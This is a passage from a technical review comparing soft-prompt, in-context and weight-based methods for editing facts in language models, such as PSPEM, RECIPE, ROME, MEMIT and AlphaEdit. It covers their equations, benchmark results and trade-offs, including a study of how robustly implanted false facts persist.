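On SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts, frozen T5 models of three sizes answered almost nothing correctly without the prompts. With the prompts and the correct entity supplied, the smallest model reached 4.3% and the other two 8.8%. The prompts evidently held facts that a frozen model could use, but the model rarely produced the expected answer from them. When dos Santos and colleagues fine-tuned the language model and kept the prompts fixed, the middle-sized model scored 58.9% with prompts and 35.1% without. The gain was smaller on questions without entity labels,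 from 25.4% to 33.1% on EntityQuestions and from 27.1% to 28.1% on TriviaQA.

These experiments added knowledge but did not test replacing it. Dos Santos and colleagues say one advantage is that an entity's prompt can be updated when facts about the entity change. For the Eiffel Tower, this would mean retraining at least two prompts, because the prompt for Paris also learned the triple that links them.

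### Producing the prompt from a sentence

Training a prompt for every new fact is slow. In *Editing Knowledge Representation of Language Model via Rephrased Prefix Prompts*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) train a converter once, then use it to turn any sentence into a soft prompt. Their method, PSPEM, addresses a failure of ordinary text prompts. Given the prompt "Danielle Darrieux was born in America", a language model still completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", which it had learned in pretraining.

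PSPEM first runs the sentence through the frozen model and takes the residual stream vector at the last token, from a middle layer. A small two-layer network expands this vector into three vectors as wide as the word embeddings. These replace the sentence in front of the continuation. Training changes only the small network, and the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p_\theta(y \mid [P; E(c)]) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(D_i \,\|\, D'_i).$$

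Here $y$ is the wanted answer ("English") and $c$ is the continuation text. $D_i$ is the model's prediction at the $i$-th word of that text when the soft vectors precede it, and $D'_i$ is its prediction when the original sentence does. The second term keeps the soft prompt's effect close to that of the original sentence. It resembles a locality penalty, but a locality penalty would keep the model's predictions close to those it makes with no prompt.

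Removing either term worsened the results on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Without the second term, the success rate was still 99.9%, but fluency fell from 628 to 317 on a score that is lower for repetitive text. A prompt can therefore produce the edited answer almost every time and still make the text that follows repetitive. Without the first term, fluency stayed high but the success rate fell to 87.6%.

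The test facts came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. Cai and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. On GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PSPEM succeeded in 99.7% of cases, and a plain sentence placed before the question succeeded in 83.8%. On GPT-J, the figures were 99.9% and 80.2%. On rephrased questions, PSPEM scored above 99% on both models, while the plain sentence scored 96.3% on GPT2-XL and 84.5% on GPT-J.

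They also tested whether an edit changed related facts. For example, they told the model that a banana has four legs and checked whether "a banana is an animal" became more likely. On GPT2-XL, related features passed a probability of 1% in 25% of cases when the model was given the statement as a sentence, and in 41% with PSPEM. With both, most cases stayed below even this low threshold. REMEDI, an earlier method that adds a vector to the subject's internal representation, reached 56%, but it also strengthened some of the original features the new statement was meant to displace.

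PSPEM does not solve the scope problem. Cai and colleagues assigned a locality score of 100, rather than measuring it, to every method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, because they assumed that a user supplies the prompt only where it belongs.

### Retrieval through a learned threshold

RECIPE, the method of Chen and colleagues, generates a prompt from a sentence and also learns when to use it. The language model stays frozen throughout. An edit and a later question go through these steps:

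1. RoBERTa, a small text encoder, reads the edited question joined to its new answer, and a small network converts the result into a 4,096-number representation $r_k$.
2. Another network expands $r_k$ into a soft prompt $p_k$ of three vectors. The system stores the pair $(r_k, p_k)$.
3. When a question $q$ arrives, the same encoder and a third network produce a representation $\tilde r_q$. The system finds the stored fact with the largest dot product $\tilde r_q^\top r_k$.
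4. The system compares this score with $\tilde r_q^\top r_\Theta$, where $r_\Theta$ represents the "knowledge sentinel", ten trainable vectors passed through the same encoder. If the fact scores higher, its three vectors go in front of the question. Otherwise the question goes to the model unchanged.

The sentinel gives every question its own threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Louvre question scores 4 with the stored Eiffel Tower fact and 6 with the sentinel, while an oddly worded Eiffel Tower question scores 3.5 with the fact and 2 with the sentinel. RECIPE correctly uses the fact only for the Eiffel Tower question, because only that question scores higher with the fact than with the sentinel. A fixed threshold couldn't do this, because it would have to accept a score of 3.5 and reject a score of 4.

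The system trains the gate and the prompts together, adding two contrastive terms to the edit loss. One pulls an edited question and its rephrasing towards their own fact and away from other facts and the sentinel. The other pulls towards the sentinel both unrelated questions and edited questions whose own fact is absent from the store.

Each stored prompt for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 contains only 12,288 numbers, but the components that produce it have about 250 million trainable parameters. Training them took about three days on one A800 GPU. After that, each edit takes 0.008 seconds and needs no gradient steps.

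The rule in step 4 returns at most one prompt, so it can apply at most one edit to a question. If someone has edited both the tower's city and the official language of Italy, a question about the language spoken around the tower depends on both edits.

### From one edit to ten thousand

Chen and colleagues tested RECIPE on Llama 2 7B, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, using the ZSRE, CounterFact and RIPE datasets. ZSRE is a question-answering set that includes rephrasings and unrelated questions. RIPE covers consequences of an edit, such as questions that combine the edited fact with other facts or use another name for the subject. The researchers applied the edits one after another and then tested all of them. The entries below give reliability, generality and locality in percent.

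| Model and dataset | After 1 edit | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ZSRE | 99.4 / 99.0 / 100.0 | 96.3 / 95.3 / 100.0 |
| Llama 2, CounterFact | 98.8 / 98.8 / 99.0 | 96.4 / 96.0 / 93.7 |
| Llama 2, RIPE | 99.4 / 89.6 / 99.8 | 95.6 / 85.5 / 92.4 |
| GPT-J, ZSRE | 99.7 / 99.4 / 100.0 | 97.5 / 96.7 / 100.0 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 98.7 / 98.6 / 98.7 | 95.8 / 95.4 / 92.0 |
| GPT-J, RIPE | 99.0 / 85.5 / 99.6 | 95.3 / 83.6 / 89.2 |
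| GPT2-XL, ZSRE | 99.7 / 99.0 / 100.0 | 96.9 / 96.4 / 100.0 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 98.7 / 98.4 / 98.7 | 96.9 / 96.3 / 93.7 |
| GPT2-XL, RIPE | 98.8 / 78.5 / 99.3 | 94.3 / 67.8 / 89.9 |

The method is weakest on the consequences of an edit. Even with a single edit in the store, which leaves little room for retrieval errors, generality is 10 to 20 points lower on RIPE than on ZSRE. Generality on RIPE is lowest in the smallest model, which may be worse at combining the edited fact with others. Locality on CounterFact and RIPE declines as the number of edits grows, as expected, since a larger store creates more chances for a false match.

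The largest test had 10,000 edits, more than RIPE contains. On ZSRE, reliability at that size was 93.8% for Llama 2, 94.8% for GPT-J and 90.6% for GPT2-XL. The next table compares the GPT2-XL results on ZSRE with those of methods that edit the model's weights. ROME changes one matrix for each fact, and MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. MEND and MALMEN use a trained network to compute the update, and WILKE chooses which layer to edit for each fact.

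| Editor | After 1 edit | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.0 / 78.4 / 79.8 | 15.5 / 11.9 / 2.0 |
| MEND | 87.2 / 80.1 / 76.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 1.9 |
| ROME | 99.5 / 86.9 / 99.3 | 17.8 / 14.2 / 1.2 |
| MEMIT | 69.1 / 50.1 / 99.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 54.7 / 66.1 / 15.0 | 7.8 / 11.1 / 5.0 |
| WILKE | 97.9 / 85.1 / 97.9 | 26.9 / 23.6 / 11.9 |
| RECIPE | 99.7 / 99.0 / 100.0 | 90.6 / 89.3 / 100.0 |

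With one edit, ROME matches RECIPE on reliability and nearly matches it on locality. After 10,000 edits, the weight-edited models have a locality near zero, which means they have lost almost all their old answers. On CounterFact, RECIPE fell from 98.7 / 98.4 / 98.7 after one edit to 93.7 / 92.7 / 88.5 after 10,000, while ROME fell from 99.4 / 45.4 / 96.0 to below 1 on all three criteria.

The comparison dates from 2024 and favours RECIPE in some ways. RECIPE trained on examples from the same datasets, while ROME and MEMIT need no such training. Applying edits one at a time also disadvantages MEMIT, which was designed to insert thousands of facts in a single update. On Llama 2, ROME reached only 53.5% reliability after a single edit. Chen and colleagues suspect that ROME and MEMIT fit that model badly because its MLPs have three weight matrices, while both methods assume two. These points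 don't fully explain the collapse under repeated edits, because ROME also collapses on GPT2-XL, where its first edit works well.

A test of general ability supports the same conclusion. After 1,000 edits, Llama 2 averaged 37.70 on four benchmarks with RECIPE and 19.2 with ROME, compared with 37.73 with no edits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model edited with ROME scored 23.0, about what guessing would give. RECIPE preserved the average mostly because its gate sends any exam question that triggers no prompt to the original model.

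### Stating the fact in words

An obvious alternative to a learned prompt is to write the new fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in front of the question. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing RECIPE's soft vectors with the embeddings of the written statement. After 100 edits, Llama 2's reliability over the three datasets was 27.4% with the written statement and 97.3% with the soft vectors, compared with 27.3% for the unedited model.

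This is hard to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' finding that a plain sentence succeeded more than 80% of the time. Part of the gap must come from scoring, because making "Rome" more probable than "Paris" is easier than making it the model's answer. But a gain of 0.1 points is surprisingly small for a statement that contains the answer. Locality in the same test was 99.98%, which would also be expected if the gate had seldom let the statement through.

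Results for LTE, another method in the same comparison, suggest that text can work much better. LTE retrieves a written edit and puts it before the question, but it also fine-tunes the language model to follow such edits. After 1,000 edits on ZSRE, Llama 2 with LTE had a reliability of 93.0%, only 3.3 points below RECIPE. However, the fine-tuning also lowered the model's average on the general benchmarks to 25.3.

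Other researchers improve the prompt text and leave the model frozen. IKE, a widely used method of in-context editing, adds three kinds of worked example: some repeat the new fact, some rephrase the question, and some show neighbouring facts that should not change. All three share the limited space in the prompt. Examples of neighbouring facts protect locality but can make the edit fail. A later method, DR-IKE, uses reinforcement learning to choose among these protective examples, but its reward counts only successful edits, so it learns to discard them.

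In 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced MO-IKE, in which a small retriever chooses among all three kinds, and their order, until it selects a stop action. Its reward includes one penalty for failing the rephrased question and another for changing a neighbouring answer. On CounterFact with Llama 3.2 3B, a simple prefix stating the fact made the new answer more probable than the old one in 55.3% of cases, and neighbouring facts were correct in 34.3%. The corresponding figures were 78.0% and 52.0% for IKE, 85.0% and 34.7% for DR-IKE, and 92.0% and 57.7% for MO-IKE. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ceiling on neighbouring facts to the limits of in-context learning.

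RECIPE's locality is far higher than MO-IKE's, but this does not show that soft vectors are more precise than words, because MO-IKE also adds its prompt before neighbouring questions, whereas RECIPE can leave its prompt out. A written prompt could be left out in the same way. Replacing RECIPE's sentinel with a fixed threshold cut locality after 1,000 edits from 95.4% to 88.6%, even though the method still used soft vectors.

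### Stored answers that resist correction

Text prompts fail in a consistent way when a model's stored answer is strong. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced this through the scores a model gives to competing answers. They told the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. The correction raised the score of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. This closed most of the gap, but the remaining 0.516 left "French" about 1.7 times as likely, so the model still answered "French". Bi and colleagues call such cases "stubborn knowledge".

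Their remedy runs the model with two prompts. A positive prompt asks for an answer based on the supplied context, and a negative one asks for an answer from the model's own knowledge. Each candidate token $x$ then gets the score

$$\log p^{+}(x) - \gamma \log p^{-}(x),$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$ in their experiments on text. The method considers only tokens that are already reasonably probable under the positive prompt, which keeps it from promoting nonsense. To see the effect, let the scores before the correction stand in for the negative prompt. "French" led by 7.055 there and leads by 0.516 under the positive prompt. Half of 7.055 minus 0.516 is about 3.0, so "English" now leads by 3.0. The price is speed, since generating a token takes 1.65 to 1.79 times as long.

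Bi and colleagues also report that, in tests with one edit at a time, plain in-context editing becomes less accurate as models get larger or receive more training, because their stored knowledge becomes harder to override. Results were mixed in tests with 1,000 edits in memory. When the model changed from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version, IKE's accuracy fell from 20.7% to 19.4% and from 20.6% to 18.8% on two sets of multi-step questions, and rose from 2.3% to 2.7% on a third. MeLLo, a method that breaks such questions into steps, was more accurate with the larger model on one set and less accurate on the other two. Retrieval errors may obscure the pattern in these tests, but two sizes of a 2023 model are weak evidence of how models much larger than these behave.

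### What a learned vector has to gain

If the finding about size holds, it strengthens the case for learned prompts, because gradient descent can keep raising the probability of "Rome" until it overtakes "Paris", while the effect of a given sentence is fixed. But a soft prompt should be compared with a well-worded sentence, since better wording might improve on a bare sentence just as much. On questions with deliberately false passages, Bi and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model followed the passage 43.4% of the time when they simply supplied it and 74.6% when they framed it as an opinion. Adding their contrastive method raised the second figure by only 1.4 points.

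RECIPE's three-vector prompt saves little time. In Chen and colleagues' timings after 10,000 edits, a question took 0.0598 seconds with RECIPE, 0.0634 with LTE's longer written prefix, and about 0.059 with the weight-edited models, which use no prefix. Three vectors also draw less of the model's attention away from a short question than a paragraph of examples would, and this could matter more than the time saved.

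These gains require days of training and access to the model's embedding layer, which a text prompt doesn't need. RECIPE also has to be trained separately for each language model. MO-IKE's retriever outputs ordinary text, so a version trained only on Llama 3.2 did as well on Mistral 7B as one trained for that model.

A learned vector is worth training mainly where a well-worded sentence fails to change the old answer. The vector would have to change that answer and its consequences while keeping the surrounding text fluent. The fairest test would compare the sentence and the vectors on facts that are hard to edit, using the same gate, model and scoring. RECIPE's comparison with text comes closest, but the written statement had almost no effect there, which makes it a doubtful baseline.

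## How prompt edits compare with weight edits

ROME matched the prompt-based method RECIPE on a single edit, but its performance collapsed after thousands of edits. ROME and soft prompt tuning begin similarly, by training a vector while the model's weights stay frozen. A soft prompt then stays outside the model and has to be supplied with each question, whereas ROME writes its vector into a weight matrix, where it can affect every later input.

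### Writing one fact into a matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran the model on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of that probability came back. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs had a larger peak effect (6.6 points) than attention (1.6 points). In the Eiffel Tower sentence, this would mean the model recalls the fact at "Tower", before it reaches "of" and has to answer.

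ROME therefore edits an MLP in a middle layer. The MLP's first matrix and a nonlinearity turn the residual stream vector into a longer vector $k$, and its second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. ROME treats $W$ as a store of key-value pairs, in which $k$ stands for the subject and $Wk$ for what the model recalls about it. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention.) An edit has three steps:

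1. Find the key. Run texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" through the model and record the vector that enters $W$ at "Tower". It varies a little with the preceding words, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings. The average is $k_*$.
2. Train the value. Replace the MLP's output $m$ at "Tower" with a free vector $z$, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent while all the weights stay frozen. The loss is

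$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p;\, m := z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid p';\, m := z)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid p')\big),$$

where $p$ is the Eiffel Tower sentence, $x_j$ is a random opening and $p'$ is "Eiffel Tower is a". The KL term discourages changes to what kind of thing the tower is. The best $z$ is $v_*$.

3. Write the pair. Replace $W$ with a matrix $\hat W$ that maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$ and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible.

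The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the existing keys and those of $V$ their values, and let $C = KK^\top$. ROME assumes that $W$ is already the least-squares fit to these pairs, so $WC = VK^\top$. Minimising $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ leaves

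$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The added matrix has rank one because it is a column times a row. Nobody can list all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The formula also gives the edit's side effects. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the edit $v_* - Wk_*$ times the fraction $(k^\top C^{-1}k_*)/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$. Suppose $k_* = (1, 1)$ and existing keys lie mostly along the second coordinate, so that $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output for a fact with key $(0, 1)$ then moves by 20% of the edit, compared with 50% if $C$ were left out of the formula. But the output for a fact with key $(1, 0)$, along the rarely used coordinate, moves by 80% instead of 50%.

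Step 2 also learns a perturbation. As in soft prompt tuning, gradient descent adjusts a vector until a frozen model answers "Rome", and a KL term limits side effects. But this vector acts on an existing token in a middle layer, whereas a soft prompt adds new positions at the input. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is in effect a steering vector for one subject, and the rank-one update makes the model add it whenever the tower's key appears. So a weight edit also works by shifting activations, and step 2 doesn't require that shift to follow a concept direction either.

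On CounterFact, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for all edited statements in GPT-2 XL and for 96.4% of rephrasings. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Fine-tuning a single layer also succeeded on every edited statement, but the correct answer was more probable in only 40.4% of cases for neighbouring subjects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister.

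The score for rephrasings was less than half as high in the RECIPE comparison, probably largely because of its stricter scoring. Meng and colleagues also note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drops the requirement that each new pair fit exactly. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the difference between the values they should give and the values they give now, the update is

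$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the estimated covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the old pairs resist. With one new fact, the update writes only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the wanted change, where $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. With the numbers of the earlier example, $s = 1.25$ and the fraction is 56%.

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first assigns layer 3 a sixth of the shift that should be present after layer 8. It then recomputes the activations, assigns layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 gets the remainder.

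After MEMIT edited 10,000 question-answering facts in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the rephrasings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME was applied to the same facts one by one, only 21.0% of the edits worked, and accuracy on unrelated questions was 0.9%. MEMIT did not have the advantage of batching in the RECIPE comparison.

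AlphaEdit is an attempt to make repeated updates safe. Instead of penalising changes to the old pairs, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, rule them out. They multiply the update by a matrix $P$ that projects onto the directions the old keys $K_0$ do not use. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

for any $\Delta$. If every old key in the earlier example lay along the second coordinate, the fact with key $(0, 1)$ would receive none of the edit instead of 20%. The edited key $(1, 1)$ could still receive it through the first coordinate. An extra term in the objective protects the facts that earlier edits inserted.

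The guarantee is limited by the sample of old keys, which comes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is at most 0.01. After 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 8B scored 98.9% on the edited statements and 94.2% on rephrasings with AlphaEdit, against 65.7% and 64.7% with MEMIT. On neighbouring facts, it scored 67.9% with AlphaEdit, better than the 51.6% with MEMIT but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The edits evidently still damage nearby facts, even though the projection should protect the sampled ones.

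### Editing the subject's representation

REMEDI, which appeared in the banana test, sits between the two families. It leaves the weights frozen, as a soft prompt does, but changes the subject's internal representation, as ROME does. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, replace the hidden state of one token in one layer with

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + A\,h_{\text{attr}} + b,$$

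where $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the model's own encoding of a text such as "plays the oboe". Training fits the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ once, over many examples. After that, the formula turns a new statement into an edit without any gradient steps, much as RECIPE turns a sentence into a soft prompt. The edit disappears as soon as nobody adds it.

Hernandez and colleagues tested REMEDI on short biographies that describe a person's work without naming the occupation, which GPT-J had to predict. With the biography in the context, the model ranked the right occupation first out of 28 in 55% of cases. Adding the REMEDI vector raised this to 71%. With only the person's first name in the context, accuracy was 5% without the vector and 66% with it. The vector alone therefore worked better than the biography it came from. A soft prompt would have to show the same kind of gain over a well-worded sentence.

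REMEDI also needs a way to find the right token each time the subject comes up. ROME doesn't, because the edited matrix responds to the subject's key automatically. But the edit can go wrong when the key matches too many inputs or too few, and more realistic tests show how often weight edits fail.

### Weight edits under realistic conditions

The editing literature reports success rates of around 96% for single edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a test set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and used several methods to correct the answers that a model had got wrong. Edited versions of Llama 2 7B then answered 38.5% of these questions correctly. The average score over three models was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under realistic scoring, so the questions were not especially hard to edit.

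Four conventions of the usual test account for the difference. The test uses the bare question that the editor trained on. It also uses teacher forcing, giving the model the correct earlier words of the answer before each prediction. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the test still gives it "Wilhelm" and checks whether it predicts "Conrad" next. The test cuts the output at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partial matches.

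Yang and colleagues isolated these effects with 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the numbers are the percentage of successful edits. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE and WISE store edits in modules beside the original weights.

| Condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
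| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No correct words supplied | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The last change lowers ROME's score by 22.7 points. Edited models often produced the right answer and then kept generating text, repeating Röntgen's name or adding something false. No user would accept this output, even though a model that repeats the right name has arguably learned the fact. Prompts can fail the same way, as PSPEM did without its second loss term.

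Yang and colleagues did not test methods that supply knowledge through the context, so it is unclear how well RECIPE would perform. It may share a weakness with GRACE, which also keeps edits outside the original weights and retrieves one when an input matches a stored key. Adding a few words of instruction cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%. RECIPE's gate might handle instructions better because it is trained on rephrasings, but an instruction changes a question more than a rephrasing does.

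Sequential edits did even worse. After 1,000 of them, FT-M averaged 40.5% over three models, and the other methods averaged 9.3%. When the researchers applied MEMIT in five batches of 20, accuracy on the first batch fell steeply as they added later batches. AlphaEdit was not part of this experiment, but another study included it in a different kind of test.

### Implanted facts under challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined whether models treat an implanted fact like the facts they learned in pretraining. They compared prompting, AlphaEdit and training on synthetic documents as ways to implant 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity, in Llama 3.3 70B.

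The researchers used text prompts rather than soft prompts. For each fact, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), and the researchers used the one that worked best. For the third method, they trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 generated documents that supported the false fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

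One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether it affected related answers, the researchers asked for things that depend on it indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Text prompts and synthetic documents both changed most of these answers. AlphaEdit often added only one aspect of a fact to the model.

A model given the false fact in a text prompt often returned to the truth when the researchers told it to answer from first principles or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the false fact and sometimes argued back, except when the fact contradicted basic science or history. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

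Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted ones. Whether the false fact came from a text prompt or document training, the classifier mostly labeled it true and the fact it replaced false. They then trained a stricter classifier to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested it on facts it had not seen. It caught most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible of those implanted through documents. They caution that a detectable difference does not prove disbelief, since the classifier may respond to some quirk of the synthetic documents.

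These results don't show whether prompt edits or weight edits work better, because document training and AlphaEdit both change what the weights compute, yet they ended up at opposite ends of the ranking. AlphaEdit was also used in a way it wasn't designed for, since the researchers had to break up each fact's several paragraphs of background into single-sentence edits.

It is hard to say how a soft prompt would have done. Unlike a text prompt, it may contain no readable claim for later text to contradict. But its vectors would still compete for attention with four turns of argument, and soft prompts are usually trained only on short questions.

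### Soft prompts and LoRA on the same task

Direct comparisons of soft prompts with weight training are easier to find for tasks than for facts. In September 2026, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compared soft prompts with LoRA on object detection. Qwen3-VL-8B had to draw boxes around objects in 20 specialised kinds of image, with ten labelled examples for each. The frozen model scored 10.8 on mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Soft prompts of one to three vectors and the best of six LoRA sizes both scored 14.2. The soft prompts had 7,168 trainable parameters on average, and that LoRA had 174.6 million.

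Although the averages were equal, the two methods differed widely on some datasets. On aerial images, LoRA scored 20.2 and the soft prompts 9.0, while on sports the soft prompts scored 13.8 and LoRA 9.6. The soft prompts sat between the image and the text query instead of at the front. That position had the best average in a comparison of placements on nine of the datasets.

Prompt tuning is sensitive to the details of optimisation. Its scores varied by 20 to 28% with the random seed, more than LoRA's did, and the scores compared here come from single runs, so the tie at 14.2 shows rough parity at most. A prompt of the wrong length can also lower the score, as on one dataset where eight vectors reduced it from 27.6 to 5.9. With a second model, Gemma 4 12B, the settings that did best in validation gained 11.0 points on average there but only 0.8 on the test images.

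The study also measured forgetting. The LoRA that matched the soft prompts lost 35% of the original model's score on a general test of questions about images, and the largest LoRA lost 56%. The soft prompts lost nothing, but only because nobody supplies them for other tasks, and an engineer could unload a LoRA adapter in the same way. The comparison shows that a large adapter does harm if it stays on, but not how a soft prompt that stays on would affect unrelated answers.

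In an experiment with a robot policy, soft prompts raised success from 5.0% to 23.3% and 31.7% on two tasks that the frozen policy almost never managed. On a third task, opening a drawer, the frozen policy already succeeded 30.0% of the time. A soft prompt lowered this to 21.7%, or raised it to 45.0% when training was stopped early, while LoRA raised it to between 66.7% and 78.3%. The paper's explanation is that a prompt shifts the whole policy, while changes in each layer can leave useful behaviour in place. If facts behave similarly, a soft prompt may need a gate more than a weight edit does.

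### Property by property

The table compares soft prompt edits with weight edits from the ROME family. Entries marked "Design" follow from how the methods work rather than from an experiment.

| Property | Soft prompt edit | Weight edit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change is stored | Vectors outside the model | One or more MLP matrices | Design |
| Who can remove it | Whoever assembles the input | Whoever holds the weights | Design |
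| When the context changes | The effect may fade, or a gate may miss the question | Instructions cost ROME and MEMIT about 6 points in the usual test | Design for prompts; Yang and colleagues for weights |
| Many edits | Stored prompts stay separate; retrieval errors increase | Updates share matrices and damage each other | Tests of both |
| Cost per question | A few extra positions, plus retrieval | None | Design; timings |
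| Access needed | Gradients in training, embedding layer in use | Reading and changing the weights | Design |
| Transfer to another model | Partial, in one test without facts | A new edit for each model | One test for prompts; design for weights |
| Implied facts | Weaker than rephrasings | Often missing | RECIPE's tests; Slocum and colleagues |

A prompt edit is easier to undo than a weight edit. Leaving out the prompt restores the original model exactly, while undoing a ROME edit requires a saved copy of the old matrix or of the update. A weight edit is better if the owner wants the change to last, because anyone who obtains the model without its prompt gets the old fact back. The weight edit remains in every copy of the model, although a learned prefix can recover some of the answers that the edit replaced.

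Prompt edits and weight edits differ most clearly when a model needs many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J's performance on neighbouring facts declined continuously over sequential MEMIT edits. Sudden collapse came sooner with ROME than with MEMIT. Separate prompts cannot overwrite each other as these weight edits can, but they need a gate like RECIPE's to choose among them.

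Weight edits add no computation per question, but they take time to make. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J take about nine hours, or roughly 3 seconds each. RECIPE is far faster per edit but takes three days to train. At the reported rate, MEMIT could make about 80,000 edits in that time, ignoring differences in hardware and model.

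Soft prompt edits and weight edits both require more access to a model than a text-only service provides. REMEDI does too, because it changes activations while the model runs.

A prompt can be loaded into a different model of the same width. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The average score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, well short of the 14.7 the prompts reached on their original model, and scores fell on seven of the 20 datasets. A ROME update can't be reused this way because its key and value refer to activations in one layer of one model, but the steps that produced it are easy to repeat on the new model.

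*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested implied facts in models that produce both text and images. If an edit makes apples blue, a picture of an apple should show a blue one. On one model, an editor gave the new answer in text for 76.3% of edits, but only 18.5% of the pictures showed it, and this was the best result for pictures. Prompting the model to write out the relevant facts before drawing raised the picture scores by up to 18.6 points. Text in the context therefore helped the model use edits already made to its weights.

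### Does a prompt edit count as an edit?

A sceptic can object that a prompt edit changes no knowledge, because the weights still store "Paris" and the prompt only masks it. On this view, "knowledge editing" is the wrong name for the method, since its entire effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

Researchers disagree on what counts as knowledge editing. Fang and colleagues divide model editing into methods that modify parameters and those that preserve them. Gao and colleagues list in-context methods such as IKE under knowledge editing. Yang and colleagues also call in-context methods knowledge editing but exclude them from their tests.

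The usual reply is that an edit should be judged by the model's behaviour. Reliability, generality and locality are all measured from the model's answers, and the definition of a knowledge edit given at the start is also about answers. ROME's own success measure compares answer probabilities, so it would be odd to hold prompts to a stricter standard. ROME also leaves much of the stored fact alone. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may give the same answer as before when asked for the most famous landmark in Paris. Whether the old fact is "untouched" is therefore a matter of degree for both prompt edits and weight edits.

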